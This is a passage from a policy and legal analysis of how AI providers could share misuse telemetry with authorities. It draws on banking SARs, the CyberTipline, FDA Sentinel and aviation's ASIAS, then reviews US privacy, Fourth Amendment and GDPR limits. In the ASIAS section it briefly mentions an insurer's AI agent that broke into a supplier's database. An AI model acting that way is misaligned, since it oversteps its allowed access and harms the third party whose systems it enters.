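Since 1992, US federal law has protected banks and their employees from civil liability for filing a suspicious activity report (SAR). FinCEN pointed banks to a 2004 Texas court decision that reaffirmed this protection. A bank may not reveal that a SAR exists, even to the customer it concerns. Five US agencies clarified in September 2026 that a bank may still discuss the underlying transactions and tell a customer that it is closing an account over suspected fraud (National Law Review's *SAR Confidentiality and Customer Communication*).

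Banks may also share suspicions with one another under section 314(b). eCFR's *Voluntary information sharing among financial institutions* requires a bank to notify FinCEN every year that it intends to share, check that the other bank has done the same, and keep the information secure. The bank may use what it learns only to detect and report money laundering or terrorism, to decide whether to serve a customer, or to comply with the related rules. A bank that breaks these conditions loses its protection from lawsuits. More than 7,200 institutions have registered, but only about 65,000 SARs, or 1.4% of the total, mentioned such sharing in fiscal 2025.

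Authorities also send information to banks. Under section 314(a), an investigator with credible evidence against someone can ask FinCEN to have banks search for that person's accounts. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN sent 1,065 requests about 6,883 subjects and received 64,259 positive responses, more than nine per subject. AI companies have no comparable channel. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI discovered the shooter's second account only after her name became public.

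#### How much the reports are used

Suspicious activity reports (SARs) help with known suspects more often than they reveal new ones. At IRS Criminal Investigation, 88.6% of the cases opened in fiscal 2025 had at least one bank filing about the main subject, but only 11.7% of investigations began with a filing. The FBI could link 38.8% of its active investigations into complex financial crime to SARs or cash reports, and 15.1% of those into international terrorism, but a link doesn't show that the report made a difference. About nine in ten users who answered a FinCEN survey called the data valuable, though FinCEN warns that the low response rate may limit the survey's findings.

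In *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry lobby group, 19 banks reported reviewing about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filing 640,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs), one for every 25 alerts. At the median bank that kept records, law enforcement followed up on 4% of SARs. The lobby group wants lighter rules, and the 4% figure leaves out investigators who read a SAR in the database and never contact the bank. Even so, the banks needed many people to sort the alerts, and employed over 14,000 in anti-money-laundering compliance.

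Cash reports are a clearer case of excess. From 2014 to 2023, law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's portal, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. With a threshold of about $72,880, the equivalent in 2023, banks would have filed at least 90% fewer reports. Thresholds for AI misuse could become outdated much faster, since a few hundred automated messages a day may soon be normal for a legitimate shop.

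Penalties push banks to file too many reports. FinCEN imposed over $1.3 billion in fines in fiscal 2025, and the law protects banks when they report, so filing a doubtful report is safer for a bank than not filing. Mondaq's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* explains that many banks filed suspicious activity reports on restaurants and other small businesses just because their cash deposits added up to more than $10,000 in a day. Some of those businesses may have lost their accounts after repeated reports. Under guidance issued in October 2025, banks need not file without a reason to suspect evasion. In April 2026, FinCEN proposed a rule that would go further by judging banks on whether their programmes work, and acknowledged that no bank can detect every illegal transaction (National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*).

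No one knows whether all this reduces crime. GAO (2024) found that the government does not collect comprehensive data on financial crime across its agencies, which makes the effect hard to judge. The best evidence of a direct benefit comes from a much smaller programme for recovering stolen money. In fiscal 2025 FinCEN made 392 referrals to foreign partners, covering $362.6 million. The partners froze half of it, and victims got back $95.5 million. Those referrals involved a known victim, a known payment and an urgent request, whereas many SARs contain only a suspicion.

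#### Project Aurora

Each bank sees only its own part of a money-laundering scheme, just as each AI provider sees only part of a fraud. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, tested whether banks could search for such schemes together without exposing their customers (*Project Aurora*, 2023). The researchers planted laundering schemes among invented payments between people, businesses and banks in several countries, which let them count how many schemes each method missed.

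The first tests used no privacy protection and compared fixed rules with four machine-learning models. Each method analysed the payments of one bank, then of one country, and then of all countries. The best model, a graph neural network, treats accounts as points and payments as lines between them, so it can recognise a chain of transfers even when each transfer looks normal. It detected about 80% of the launderers when it analysed all countries' payments.

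BIS then tried to protect privacy, first with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. The encrypted payments were too large to process, even with 70 gigabytes of memory. BIS therefore encrypted only sensitive fields, such as account identifiers, and had each bank add random noise to its transaction data before sending it to a central system. It also tested federated learning, in which each bank trains a model on its own data and shares only the changes to the model.

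| Arrangement | Launderers detected | False alarms compared with fixed rules at each bank |
|---|---|---|
| Each bank alone, with fixed rules | Up to 25% | – |
| Banks train a shared model but pool no payments | Between 60% and 70% | 40% fewer |
| Banks pool protected payments within each country | About 60% | Nearly 80% fewer |
| National pools, with a model trained across countries | 70% | Over 75% fewer |
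| All countries pool protected payments | About 75% | 80% fewer |

Privacy protection seems to have reduced detection only slightly, from about 80% to 75% when all countries' payments were used. The threefold improvement that BIS emphasises is harder to interpret, because it compares old rules at separate banks with new models on pooled data. Better models account for much of the improvement. A graph neural network at a single bank already produced 40% fewer false alarms than the rules, the same reduction that banks achieved by training a shared model. Pooling the payments brought a larger reduction and also showed how launderers in different countries were connected.

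The test was also easier than detecting real money laundering. Every bank recorded its data in the same format with nothing missing, no scheme lasted more than 14 days, and the launderers did not change their methods. BIS made no assumption about who would receive the alerts, and choosing the recipient would be one of the hardest decisions in a real system. It also warned that encrypted data may still count as personal data if someone holds a key that links it to the customer.

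BIS's *Project Aurora* (2025) announced a second phase with real-world trials but gave no results. A related experiment with the Bank of England used 308 million invented transactions from 1.8 million accounts (BIS's *Project Hertha*). Analysing payments across the whole system helped banks find 12% more illicit accounts and improved detection of unfamiliar patterns by 26%, according to The Paypers' *BIS and BoE test AI to spot financial crime in retail payments*. The two projects used different data and baselines, but 12% may be more realistic for companies that already have good detection of their own.

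### The CyberTipline

NCMEC, the US clearinghouse that receives OpenAI's reports of child sexual abuse material, has run the CyberTipline since 1998. The law requires platforms to report the material they become aware of, but not to look for it. NCMEC uses details such as the network address to work out where the user is, and forwards the report to the police there.

NCMEC and the companies also share lists of perceptual hashes, which are fingerprints of known images. Apple planned to use similar hashes, but most platforms compare them with uploads on their own servers. A company can then recognise an image that another company found years ago without either of them storing it. The lists protect the identity only of people whose pictures don't match, because the purpose of a report is to identify the person whose picture does.

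The CyberTipline received about 36 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. Platforms had begun to bundle duplicate reports about the same viral image, and the 2024 reports covered about 29 million separate incidents, so the drop does not show that abuse fell by nearly half.

Researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory interviewed police, platform staff and NCMEC employees for a 2024 study. They concluded that the reporting system is enormously valuable and leads to the rescue of children, but that police receive far more reports than they can investigate and cannot tell which matter most. For example, two reports may each describe one uploaded image, even though one uploader is abusing a child at home and the other shared a notorious picture out of outrage or as a sick joke. Platforms often leave out details that would help police tell these cases apart.

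Ireland received about 4,200 referrals through NCMEC in 2020, and police confirmed only about a fifth as abuse material. In 2025 Amazon added hundreds of thousands of reports about images it had found in data collected for training AI, but NCMEC could do little with them because Amazon did not provide details of where the images came from.

If an automated system flags a file that nobody at the company has looked at, US police may need a warrant to open it, because some courts treat opening it as a new search. The same problem could affect Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) and similar automated systems if they ever sent data to police.

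### Sentinel and the bleeding question

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can monitor medicines without collecting patients' records. Its Sentinel system, which began as a pilot in 2009, covers the records of more than 100 million people, held by health insurers and hospital groups. These data partners convert their records into a common format. When the FDA has a question, a coordinating centre sends every partner the same program. Each partner runs it behind its own firewall, checks the output and returns summary tables. Names and full medical histories normally stay with the partner.

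One early question concerned dabigatran, a blood thinner that the FDA approved in October 2010 as an alternative to warfarin. During 2011, doctors and patients sent the agency thousands of reports of serious side effects, many of them about bleeding and several hundred about deaths. But warfarin causes bleeding too, and doctors who had prescribed it for decades seldom reported it. The reports also left out patients who took dabigatran without trouble, so they could not be used to calculate how often the drug caused harm.

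The FDA asked Sentinel's partners to find people who had started either drug between October 2010 and December 2011. The program counted the days each group spent on its drug and the hospital diagnoses of bleeding in the brain or gut. Each group's rate was

$$\text{bleeding rate}=\frac{\text{number of bleeds}}{\text{days of treatment}}\times 100{,}000.$$

The combined rate was 1.8 to 2.6 times as high for warfarin as for dabigatran. In November 2012 the FDA announced that dabigatran did not appear to cause more bleeding than warfarin, and it left its advice to doctors unchanged.

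That answer was incomplete because the quick analysis did not fully adjust for differences between the two groups, such as age and other illnesses. In 2014 the FDA published a more careful study of over 134,000 older patients in Medicare, the public insurance scheme. Those on dabigatran had fewer strokes, less bleeding in the brain and fewer deaths, but more bleeding in the gut. The quick analysis had been enough to show that the many reports did not justify withdrawing the drug, but it was too crude to determine the risk of each kind of bleeding.

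### ASIAS and protection from punishment

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the airlines started the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme, ASIAS, in 2007. Participating airlines now account for nearly all US airline traffic. They contribute their aircraft's recordings of speed, altitude and other measurements, and pilots' accounts of mistakes. MITRE, the nonprofit that combined the Covid app totals, runs the system. It removes details that identify crews and gives the FAA and the industry combined results. An airline can compare its own record with the average.

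Airlines agreed to this partly because the law limits punishment. FAA rules bar the agency from using data from approved flight-recording programmes to penalise an airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. A pilot who reports descending too low by mistake can therefore help prevent a crash at little personal risk. The protection also limits oversight. In 2013 the US transportation department's inspector general found that the FAA's own inspectors had only limited access to ASIAS, which they might have used to decide which airlines to examine more closely.

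ASIAS has helped locate places where aircraft repeatedly set off warnings about nearby terrain, and the FAA has changed routes in response. The number of crashes this prevented is hard to estimate because fatal airline accidents were already rare when the programme began. Data can also go unused. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, investigators found that planes and helicopters had come close to each other there 15,214 times before, among about 944,000 flights. The records had existed for years, but nobody had acted on the pattern. In healthcare, too, Stein and colleagues note that incident reporting works best when a report leads to a standard corrective action.

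### How the designs compare

| | Bank reports | CyberTipline | Sentinel | ASIAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is sent | Named suspicions and large cash transactions | Images and account details | Summary tables in answer to a query | Flight measurements and crews' reports |
| Who keeps the raw data | Banks; FinCEN stores the reports | Platforms; NCMEC stores the reports | Insurers and hospital groups | Airlines; MITRE holds the shared data |
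| Privacy protection | Limits on access, secrecy about SARs | Fingerprints limit what platforms search for; reports identify users | Records stay with their holders | MITRE removes identities; limits on punishment |
| Volume | 4.8 million SARs and 21.5 million cash reports in fiscal 2025 | 20.5 million reports in 2024 | Records of over 100 million people, used only when the FDA asks | Nearly all US airline traffic |
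| Known usefulness | Strong support for existing cases; effect on crime unknown | Leads to rescues, but police can't keep up | Answers specific questions, sometimes incompletely | Reveals hazards; number of crashes prevented unknown |

Sentinel and ASIAS produce rates because they count defined events among a known number of patients or flights. Hospitals code brain haemorrhages in a standard way, and altimeters measure height in feet. Both systems also deal with identified organisations that have a reason to cooperate. The two systems that report suspects to investigators have struggled with the volume of reports, even though an abuse image is far easier to define than a suspicious payment.

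AI misuse resembles suspicious payments. Two providers can disagree about when persuasion becomes fraud, and a provider often can't count the people using its model through a developer's API key. Authorities can easily list the large API providers but not the resellers, so they would know only some of the reporting companies.

Misuse also changes in response to monitoring, unlike blood vessel disease in patients. For example, an authority might ask providers to count accounts that send more than 100 messages a week requesting card details. If the rate drops from 30 per 100,000 accounts in March to 12 in April, fraud may have fallen, or fraudsters may have learned to stay below the threshold.

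### What AI telemetry could borrow

Sentinel's method of sending the question to the data suits logs held by customers. An authority could publish a definition of a refund scam, and the software that already scans EFS records could return the number of matching accounts, the number of accounts searched and the share it could not search. Companies would first have to agree on a common format, as Sentinel's partners did. Historical questions would be harder to answer because EFS requires customers to keep conversations for only 30 days, whereas the dabigatran analysis covered more than 14 months of records. Unless providers stored weekly counts, an authority that thought of a new question in December could not get an answer for June.

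Sentinel's partners can also check a diagnosis against the patient's medical file. AI providers would need a similar check, such as permission to have a small random sample of flagged conversations reviewed.

ASIAS offers a model for reporting accidents. If the insurer whose AI agent broke into a supplier's database could report the event to a trusted third party without risking a fine, other companies might learn how to prevent similar accidents. The protection should exclude deliberate misuse, as the aviation rules do. Such a system would be useless against the dating-app studio, because deception was its business.

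AI companies could adopt banking's rules for sharing information with one another. A provider could tell a competitor about a suspected fraud network, with protection from lawsuits as long as both used the information only to investigate and block the network. The low use of section 314(b) suggests that permission alone won't produce much sharing. Investigators could also send providers a suspect's name or email address, as section 314(a) allows with banks, but each request would need credible evidence against that person.

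The rule that banks must keep their reports secret from the customer conflicts directly with EFS, which sends its alert to the customer. For AI misuse, the banks' rule would be suitable only when the customer is the suspect. It would harm a customer whose API key had been stolen, because they would not be told.

Requiring AI companies to report every suspicion and name the user, as banks do with customers, would work badly. Banks need thousands of staff to sort their alerts, whereas AI companies built their new systems to keep their own employees from reading such material. If a law protected companies whenever they made a referral and punished them whenever they missed one, they would probably send police many weak referrals. A duty to refer would work better if it covered only a narrow category, such as credible plans to kill, and if each referral had to state the evidence, the urgency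 and whether a person had reviewed the text. Police could then tell the company which referrals had been useful, and the company could adjust its threshold.

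## Legal texts on what may be disclosed

A US statute requires banks to report suspicious customers and protects them from lawsuits for doing so. AI providers have similar duties only for images of child abuse and, in some places, serious incidents. To send an authority anything else, they must comply with general privacy laws, the most important of which in the US dates from 1986.

Whether a provider may send a message depends on what it contains. A noisy total might read "refund scams, about 617 accounts this week". A safety signal about a business customer might read "account 8841, offensive cyber, high severity". A referral might include a whole conversation in which a user describes a plan to shoot people at a school.

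### What a US provider may volunteer

The Stored Communications Act (SCA) of 1986 restricts disclosures by companies that carry, store or process communications for the public. Under Section 2702, which FindLaw reproduces, a provider may not knowingly reveal the contents of a communication to anyone. It also may not give a government body "a record or other information pertaining to a subscriber" or customer, but it may give such records to anyone else. Both rules have exceptions for emergencies, consent, and protecting the provider's own rights or property.

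#### The noisy total

The Stored Communications Act (SCA) doesn't mention aggregate data. The Department of Justice's *Sharing Cyberthreat Information Under 18 USC § 2702(a)(3)* (2014) concludes that a provider may give the government aggregate data that contain no text and reveal nothing about a particular customer. The department argues that if all aggregate data counted as customer records, the words "pertaining to a subscriber" would have no effect. It also relies on the singular "a subscriber", which is a weak argument because in US statutes the singular normally includes the plural.

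Two other federal laws, on telephone and cable companies, expressly allow the disclosure of aggregate data. The department admits that this could count against its view, because Congress evidently knew how to write such an exemption and left it out of the SCA. It answers that the other laws show Congress never regarded aggregates as a threat to privacy. That seems reasonable, but the paper does not bind courts, and a customer who disagreed could sue the provider.

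In the department's examples, a provider may report an unusual surge in traffic across its network, but not the total traffic to one customer's fixed network address. By that test, "617 accounts across three providers" should pass, but "617 accounts, nearly all from one reseller" should not.

The privacy noise may have to protect businesses as well as the people in the conversations, because the Stored Communications Act (SCA) protects customers, and an API provider's customers are mostly businesses. Hiding only the people makes a fraud count more useful, but a total that revealed that one bank had many flags would disclose information about a customer. The provider might therefore have to cap each organisation's contribution or withhold totals that one organisation dominates.

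The department's paper also doesn't address whether statistics derived from content are themselves content, which matters for AI. It covers only non-content data, such as file sizes and traffic volumes, whereas a count of refund scams comes from a classifier that has processed the conversations themselves. Federal law defines contents as information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication, and a label such as "refund scam" describes the substance of a chat. The argument for treating a total over hundreds of accounts as contents is weaker, because the total doesn't describe any particular chat.

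In 2020, mobile advertising companies shared aggregate phone-location trends with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. *Government Access to Mobile Phone Data for Contact Tracing* (Panduranga, Hecht-Felella and Koreh, 2020) found few legal limits on such sharing and warned that one agency can often pass what it receives to another. A health department's figures could therefore end up with the police. An AI telemetry scheme would need its own limits on reuse because the SCA supplies none for aggregates.

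#### The safety signal

The message about account 8841 is much harder to justify because it concerns one customer. Replacing the customer's name with a code doesn't help, because under the department's test a record is off limits if it provides information about a customer, even without identifying them.

A provider could send the same signal to another AI company or a private clearinghouse, because the ban on sharing records applies only to government recipients. But if a label such as "offensive cyber" reveals content, it doesn't count as a record, and the provider can't send it to anyone unless an exception applies.

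Consent is the most practical exception. For a storage or processing service, the subscriber can consent to disclosure, and for API traffic the subscriber is normally the downstream developer. A clause in the API contract could therefore allow the provider to disclose safety signals, and perhaps even text, without asking the end users. The developer would still have to keep its own promises to those users. Panduranga and colleagues note that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against misleading privacy policies, though they doubt it would do so when the federal government wanted the data.

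#### The conversation

A conversation is content, so the provider always needs an exception to disclose it voluntarily. The emergency exception allows disclosure, but doesn't mandate it, if the provider believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay.

The exception does not include the word "imminent", which OpenAI used in 2026 to explain why it had not reported the Tumbler Ridge account. The law may have allowed OpenAI to warn the police in more cases than its own criteria did. The exception does not permit a provider to report every dark remark, since few of them require disclosure without delay.

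The SCA defines a governmental entity as a US federal, state or local body, which leaves out the Canadian police in the Tumbler Ridge case. Read literally, its emergency exception doesn't allow a provider to send them a chat, but its ban on giving customer records to governments doesn't stop the provider from sending them account 8841's details. A court might not accept that reading for records, because another clause allows disclosures to foreign governments under certain international agreements. That clause would be unnecessary for records if providers could already share them freely.

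The other exceptions fit some of the cases in Anthropic's threat report better than others. The bird-flu researcher's work could in theory have contributed to many deaths, but it went on for weeks, and a court might ask why the police could not have obtained a warrant. The dating-app studio cheated 25,000 people but put nobody's life in danger. Anthropic was the victim of the Alibaba-linked campaign to copy its model, so it could invoke the protection of its own property. The law thus gives a provider more freedom to report the copying of its model than to report fraud against other people.

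Another exception covers text that a provider obtained "inadvertently" and that appears to relate to a crime. A company that runs a classifier to look for crimes would struggle to claim that it obtained the text inadvertently.

### Whether the Act covers AI providers

All of this assumes that the SCA applies to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The SCA covers electronic communication services, which let users send or receive messages, and remote computing services, which offer storage or processing to the public.

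Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that AI companies belong to at least one of these groups and that both prompts and responses are protected content. For over 20 years, courts have treated a visit to a website as an electronic communication, even though a computer is at the other end. A federal agent cited the SCA when applying for a warrant to OpenAI, which suggests that the government agrees, though Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may have copied the wording from an earlier application.

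Other specialists lean the same way. Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* lists OpenAI beside Google and Verizon as a company governed by the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, which includes the SCA. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* summarises a panel on which lawyers thought many chatbots were probably both kinds of service that the SCA covers. But Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) found no reported decision on whether the SCA protects a one-to-one conversation with a chatbot as a communication.

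One argument against SCA coverage is that exchanging messages with customers doesn't make a company a communications service. A federal court rejected a claim against the airline JetBlue on roughly this ground in 2005. The Congressional Research Service's *Stored Communications Act* adds that the SCA does not apply when the government seeks records from a party to the communication. A chatbot company could argue that it is a party because the user is writing to it.

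Another argument comes from a California murder case in which Adrian Pina, charged with killing his brother, sought the brother's social media messages for his defence. In 2024 the California Court of Appeal held that the Stored Communications Act did not cover Snap and Meta because they could access and use customers' data for their own business purposes. TLPC, a University of Colorado law clinic that filed a brief in the case, considers this reading novel. The California Supreme Court agreed in September 2024 to review the decision, and GMSR's *Snap, Inc. v. Superior Court* showed no ruling as of July 2026.

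If the Court of Appeal is right, a company that trains its models on customers' chats could disclose them more freely than a company that promises never to use them. API providers that serve businesses would then have a stronger case that the Stored Communications Act covers them, because their contracts often limit them to processing the customer's data, which is close to the Act's definition of a remote computing service. Scanning for abuse could weaken that case if a court considered it a purpose of the provider's own. To be covered, the service must also be open to the public. Anyone with a payment card can buy ordinary API access, but only approved partners can use Anthropic's Mythos models, so different products from one company could have different legal status.

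Congress could settle much of this with a definition. *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (Pell and Salgado, 2026) proposes a definition of "processing services" and a single warrant rule for all content. Until a court or Congress decides, a cautious provider will assume that the SCA applies, because customers could sue it if it wrongly assumed otherwise.

### When a provider searches for the government

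The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, but only by the government. A company that scans its own traffic for its own reasons needs no warrant and can report what it finds. But if it searches on the government's behalf, it becomes the government's agent and the amendment applies.

Many courts ask whether officials knew about a company's search and went along with it, and whether the company mainly wanted to help the police or serve its own interests. A provider that looks for stolen API keys to protect its customers has a clear purpose of its own, even if the FBI welcomes the results. It has no such purpose if it starts searching for mentions of a protest because a detective asked.

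#### The Ackerman case

In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's automated filter found that one of four images attached to an email matched the hash of a known child abuse image. AOL forwarded the email, without opening it, to NCMEC, the clearinghouse for such reports. An analyst there opened the email and looked at all four attachments.

The appeals court held that NCMEC, though formally a private nonprofit, counted as part of the government because federal law gave it special powers and duties. The court added that even if NCMEC were not part of the government, it had acted as the government's agent. The analyst who opened the email could see more than AOL's filter had detected, so opening it was a new search and ordinarily needed a warrant. Ackerman's conviction was upheld because a later ruling found that NCMEC had acted in good faith.

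A telemetry clearinghouse that Congress set up with similar powers could face the same problem, whatever its legal form. Recipients of its alerts might also need a warrant to read the flagged text. Appeals courts disagree about whether officials need a warrant to open a file that matches a known image. One court allowed it without a warrant in 2018, and another required a warrant in 2021. The matches in those cases were almost certainly correct, so they gave officials a stronger reason to look than a classifier's guess that a chat is fraudulent would.

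#### Why a mandate is riskier

A law can require companies to report what they find without turning them into government agents. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) cites *United States v. Rosenow*, in which the appeals court distinguished "mandated reporting" from "mandated searching" because communications companies remained free not to search. If Congress ordered every provider to scan every chat, providers would lose that freedom, and defendants could argue that the government had searched millions of people without a warrant. A judge might then exclude evidence that would have been admissible if the scan had been voluntary.

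The Fourth Amendment can apply to a private company's search that the government strongly encourages but does not order. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied it to drug tests that federal rules authorised railways to carry out but did not require, because the government had made clear that it wanted the tests and a share of the results. A voluntary agreement between AI companies and the White House could therefore still bring the companies' searches under the Fourth Amendment if officials specified what to search for and received the findings.

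The Supreme Court nevertheless upheld the railway tests without requiring warrants, because they were meant to prevent accidents, not to prosecute workers. A mandate to report only totals to a safety agency might survive on similar reasoning, but a mandate to send names to the police would be much harder to defend.

The Supreme Court's 2005 ruling on drug-sniffing dogs offers weak support for treating scanning as legally harmless when only a total is released. The Court held that a dog's sniff of a car during a lawful traffic stop is not a search, because it can reveal only drugs, which nobody has a right to possess. A misuse classifier would mostly reveal lawful conversations if only one flag in 1,100 is correct, as in the earlier example of rare harm.

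#### Whether chats have constitutional protection

For decades, the U.S. Supreme Court held that people lose their expectation of privacy in information they hand to a company, such as bank records. It narrowed this third-party doctrine for phone-location records in 2018 and went further in June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a credit union robbery had used a geofence warrant, which requires a company to identify phones that were near a crime. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026), the justices held that obtaining location history from a third party is a search, and sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the warrant was reasonable. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the vote was 6–3 and that people keep their privacy rights even if they opted into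 Google's location history.

*Chatrie* concerned location records, so it doesn't settle whether chats are protected. The legal directory Best Lawyers considers a 2010 appeals court ruling more important because it required a warrant for emails held by a commercial provider. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (May 2026) found no federal decision on whether users have a reasonable expectation of privacy in chatbot histories. After *Chatrie*, it would be risky to design a scheme that assumes they don't.

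The same uncertainty affects what an authority could do after receiving a total. If it learned of 617 refund scammers, it might want a reverse warrant, which requires a company to identify unknown suspects from a description of what they did. In September 2025 federal investigators obtained one for a ChatGPT user in a child exploitation case. They knew the suspect had asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*, and used that prompt to identify the account. A prompt that unusual probably matches one person, but a polite message about a late parcel could match thousands of innocent accounts. One appeals court ruled in 2024 that geofence warrants are unconstitutional general warrants, and *Chatrie* left open whether the warrant used in *Chatrie* itself was valid.

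Pfefferkorn warns AI companies that such requests can multiply. Geofence warrants grew to more than a quarter of all US warrants Google received, until Google changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer answer them. Customer-held logs could similarly prevent AI providers from answering requests.

#### The case for a narrow mandate

De Mello Barreto thinks a limited duty to monitor may still be justified, because a law that requires only reporting gives companies a reason not to look. He points to the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires banks to keep records as well as file reports. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1974, partly because the Act targeted particular kinds of transactions and did not give the government direct access to the records without legal process.

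An AI version of the scheme might cover only attempts to build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. Automated systems would scan for indicators that the law defined in advance. Companies could not send unflagged conversations in bulk, and they would delete the data after a fixed period unless a warrant preserved it. The police could not use the findings to pursue other crimes. An independent board would watch for the scheme's expansion, and people could sue over improper access.

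These limits make the proposal easier to defend, but they don't remove the constitutional objection to compulsory searching. Bank records reveal less than conversations, and de Mello Barreto himself considers blanket monitoring constitutionally suspect. He wrote before *Chatrie*, which strengthens that concern. His proposal covers only rare catastrophic uses. Totals reveal little about these, so an authority would eventually need to identify someone.

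A recordkeeping rule looks legally safer than a scanning rule. Congress could require that 30 days of traffic from the most capable models be kept, and let officials read it only through legal process. The precedent on bank records would support such a law, though less firmly than before the recent rulings on digital records.

### Cyber threats, rivals and public records

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes many of these obstacles for cyber threats. It allows companies to share "cyber threat indicators" with the federal government and with one another despite other laws, including the SCA. An indicator might be the address of a server that controls hacked computers or a description of how an attacker gets past a security control. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. If the company follows the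 rules, the Act protects it from lawsuits and federal antitrust liability and exempts the information from public-records requests.

The thief who uses an insurer's API key to probe other companies' networks would probably qualify, so the provider could share the addresses the thief attacked from. The refund scam mostly would not, because it deceives people without breaking into a computer. The dating-app studio and the bird-flu researcher would not qualify either. A signal reading "offensive cyber, high severity" is also a doubtful indicator, because it doesn't describe the threat well enough for anyone to defend against it.

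The act is an unstable basis for a permanent system. It lapsed on 30 September 2025, and in November Congress revived it only until 30 January 2026. After that date, it protects providers only if Congress extends it again, so a provider would have to confirm that the act was in force on the day it shared anything. When the act is not in force, the ordinary limits on disclosure apply even to information about cyber threats.

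Antitrust law is the main concern when rivals share information without that exemption. US law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and exchanging prices, sales or customer plans can help companies form them. The Department of Justice and the FTC stated in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to cause antitrust problems, since such information is usually technical and reveals little about prices or business plans. A list of web addresses from scam messages resembles cyber threat information, but a breakdown of each provider's active customers by industry does not and should therefore go only to the authority.

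Providers take a greater legal risk when they respond to misuse jointly than when they only warn each other about it. If the large providers agreed to ban any account that one of them flagged, a single false alarm could cut a legitimate security tester off from most of the market, and the tester might sue them for a group boycott. The providers would be safer sharing the evidence and deciding separately whether to ban the account.

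Information that reaches a US agency also becomes subject to the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can request government records. Agencies may withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In 2019 the Supreme Court made it easier to claim that commercial information is confidential by holding that a company need not show substantial competitive harm from disclosure. The company only has to show that it actually and customarily keeps the information private, at least when the government has promised confidentiality. State rules differ. California's incident-reporting law exempts its reports from the state's public-records act, and a telemetry law could do the same for safety signals while requiring the agency to publish totals.

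Providers would have reason to insist on such terms, because a classifier's threshold may be a trade secret and publishing it would show fraudsters how far they could go. The executive order on AI security of 2 June 2026 offers a partial precedent. According to Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026), the order makes early government access to the strongest models voluntary and subject to confidentiality, limits on use and protection of intellectual property. It also creates a clearinghouse under the Treasury, but for software flaws, not data on how people misuse models.

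### The preservation order against OpenAI

Courts can demand stored conversations even when no police force or regulator has asked for them. The New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted to know whether ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data" that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI objected that this meant storing billions of conversations, including chats users thought they had deleted, but the district judge upheld the order.

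The duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025. On 5 January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein affirmed an order requiring OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT logs with identifying details removed, according to an opinion piece in Common Dreams. He considered the users' privacy interest weaker than that of people whose phone calls are wiretapped, because the users had voluntarily given the text to a company that kept it in the ordinary course of business. In *Chatrie*, the court has since rejected a similar argument about location data, though that case concerned police searches, not evidence in a civil case.

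Experiments by Lermen and colleagues suggest that removing names may not have protected everyone in those logs, though the judge could limit who read them and for what purpose.

OpenAI said the preservation order did not affect API customers with zero data retention (ZDR), because there were no logs to preserve. Any telemetry law that required longer retention would therefore expose more conversations to lawsuits unrelated to safety. A deletion deadline would limit this exposure only until a judge ordered a company to suspend deletion.

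When customers hold the logs, legal demands for them go to the customer rather than the AI provider. Colorado Lawyer explains that the SCA probably stops outsiders from using a civil subpoena to get chats from an AI provider, but doesn't excuse the parties to a lawsuit from producing records they control. An insurer that stores 30 days of Claude traffic in its own cloud account could have to search those records when a policyholder sues it. Litigants would have much less interest in a total with noise added, and an authority that received only totals would have no conversations to hand over.

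### European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects living people, not companies, so a signal about a business account may be easier to send under the GDPR than under the SCA. But the GDPR applies to nearly everything a company does with personal data, including counting, so the steps before a disclosure matter as much as the disclosure itself.

#### Who is responsible

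Under the GDPR, the controller decides why and how to use personal data, and the processor handles the data on the controller's instructions. If a Portuguese bank builds a help window on Claude, the bank is normally the controller and Anthropic the processor, because the bank decides to send customers' questions to the model and Anthropic answers them under a contract.

If Anthropic then used those questions to compile fraud statistics for a regulator, it would be pursuing a purpose the bank had not chosen. The GDPR treats a processor that does this as a controller, so Anthropic would need its own legal basis and would have to inform people. If a provider and an authority designed the scheme together, they might be joint controllers. It would be simpler in this respect for the bank to run an approved query on its own logs, as insurers do for the US drug regulator. The bank would remain the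 controller, though it too would need a legal basis.

#### When data are anonymous

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data. Data is anonymous if nobody could identify a person from it by means they are reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology. A differentially private total over thousands of accounts should meet this test if the privacy budget (ε) is small and doesn't grow with every report. The regulation doesn't set a value of ε, but a formal guarantee at ε = 21, like the one in Google's membership test, is unlikely to satisfy a careful data protection authority.

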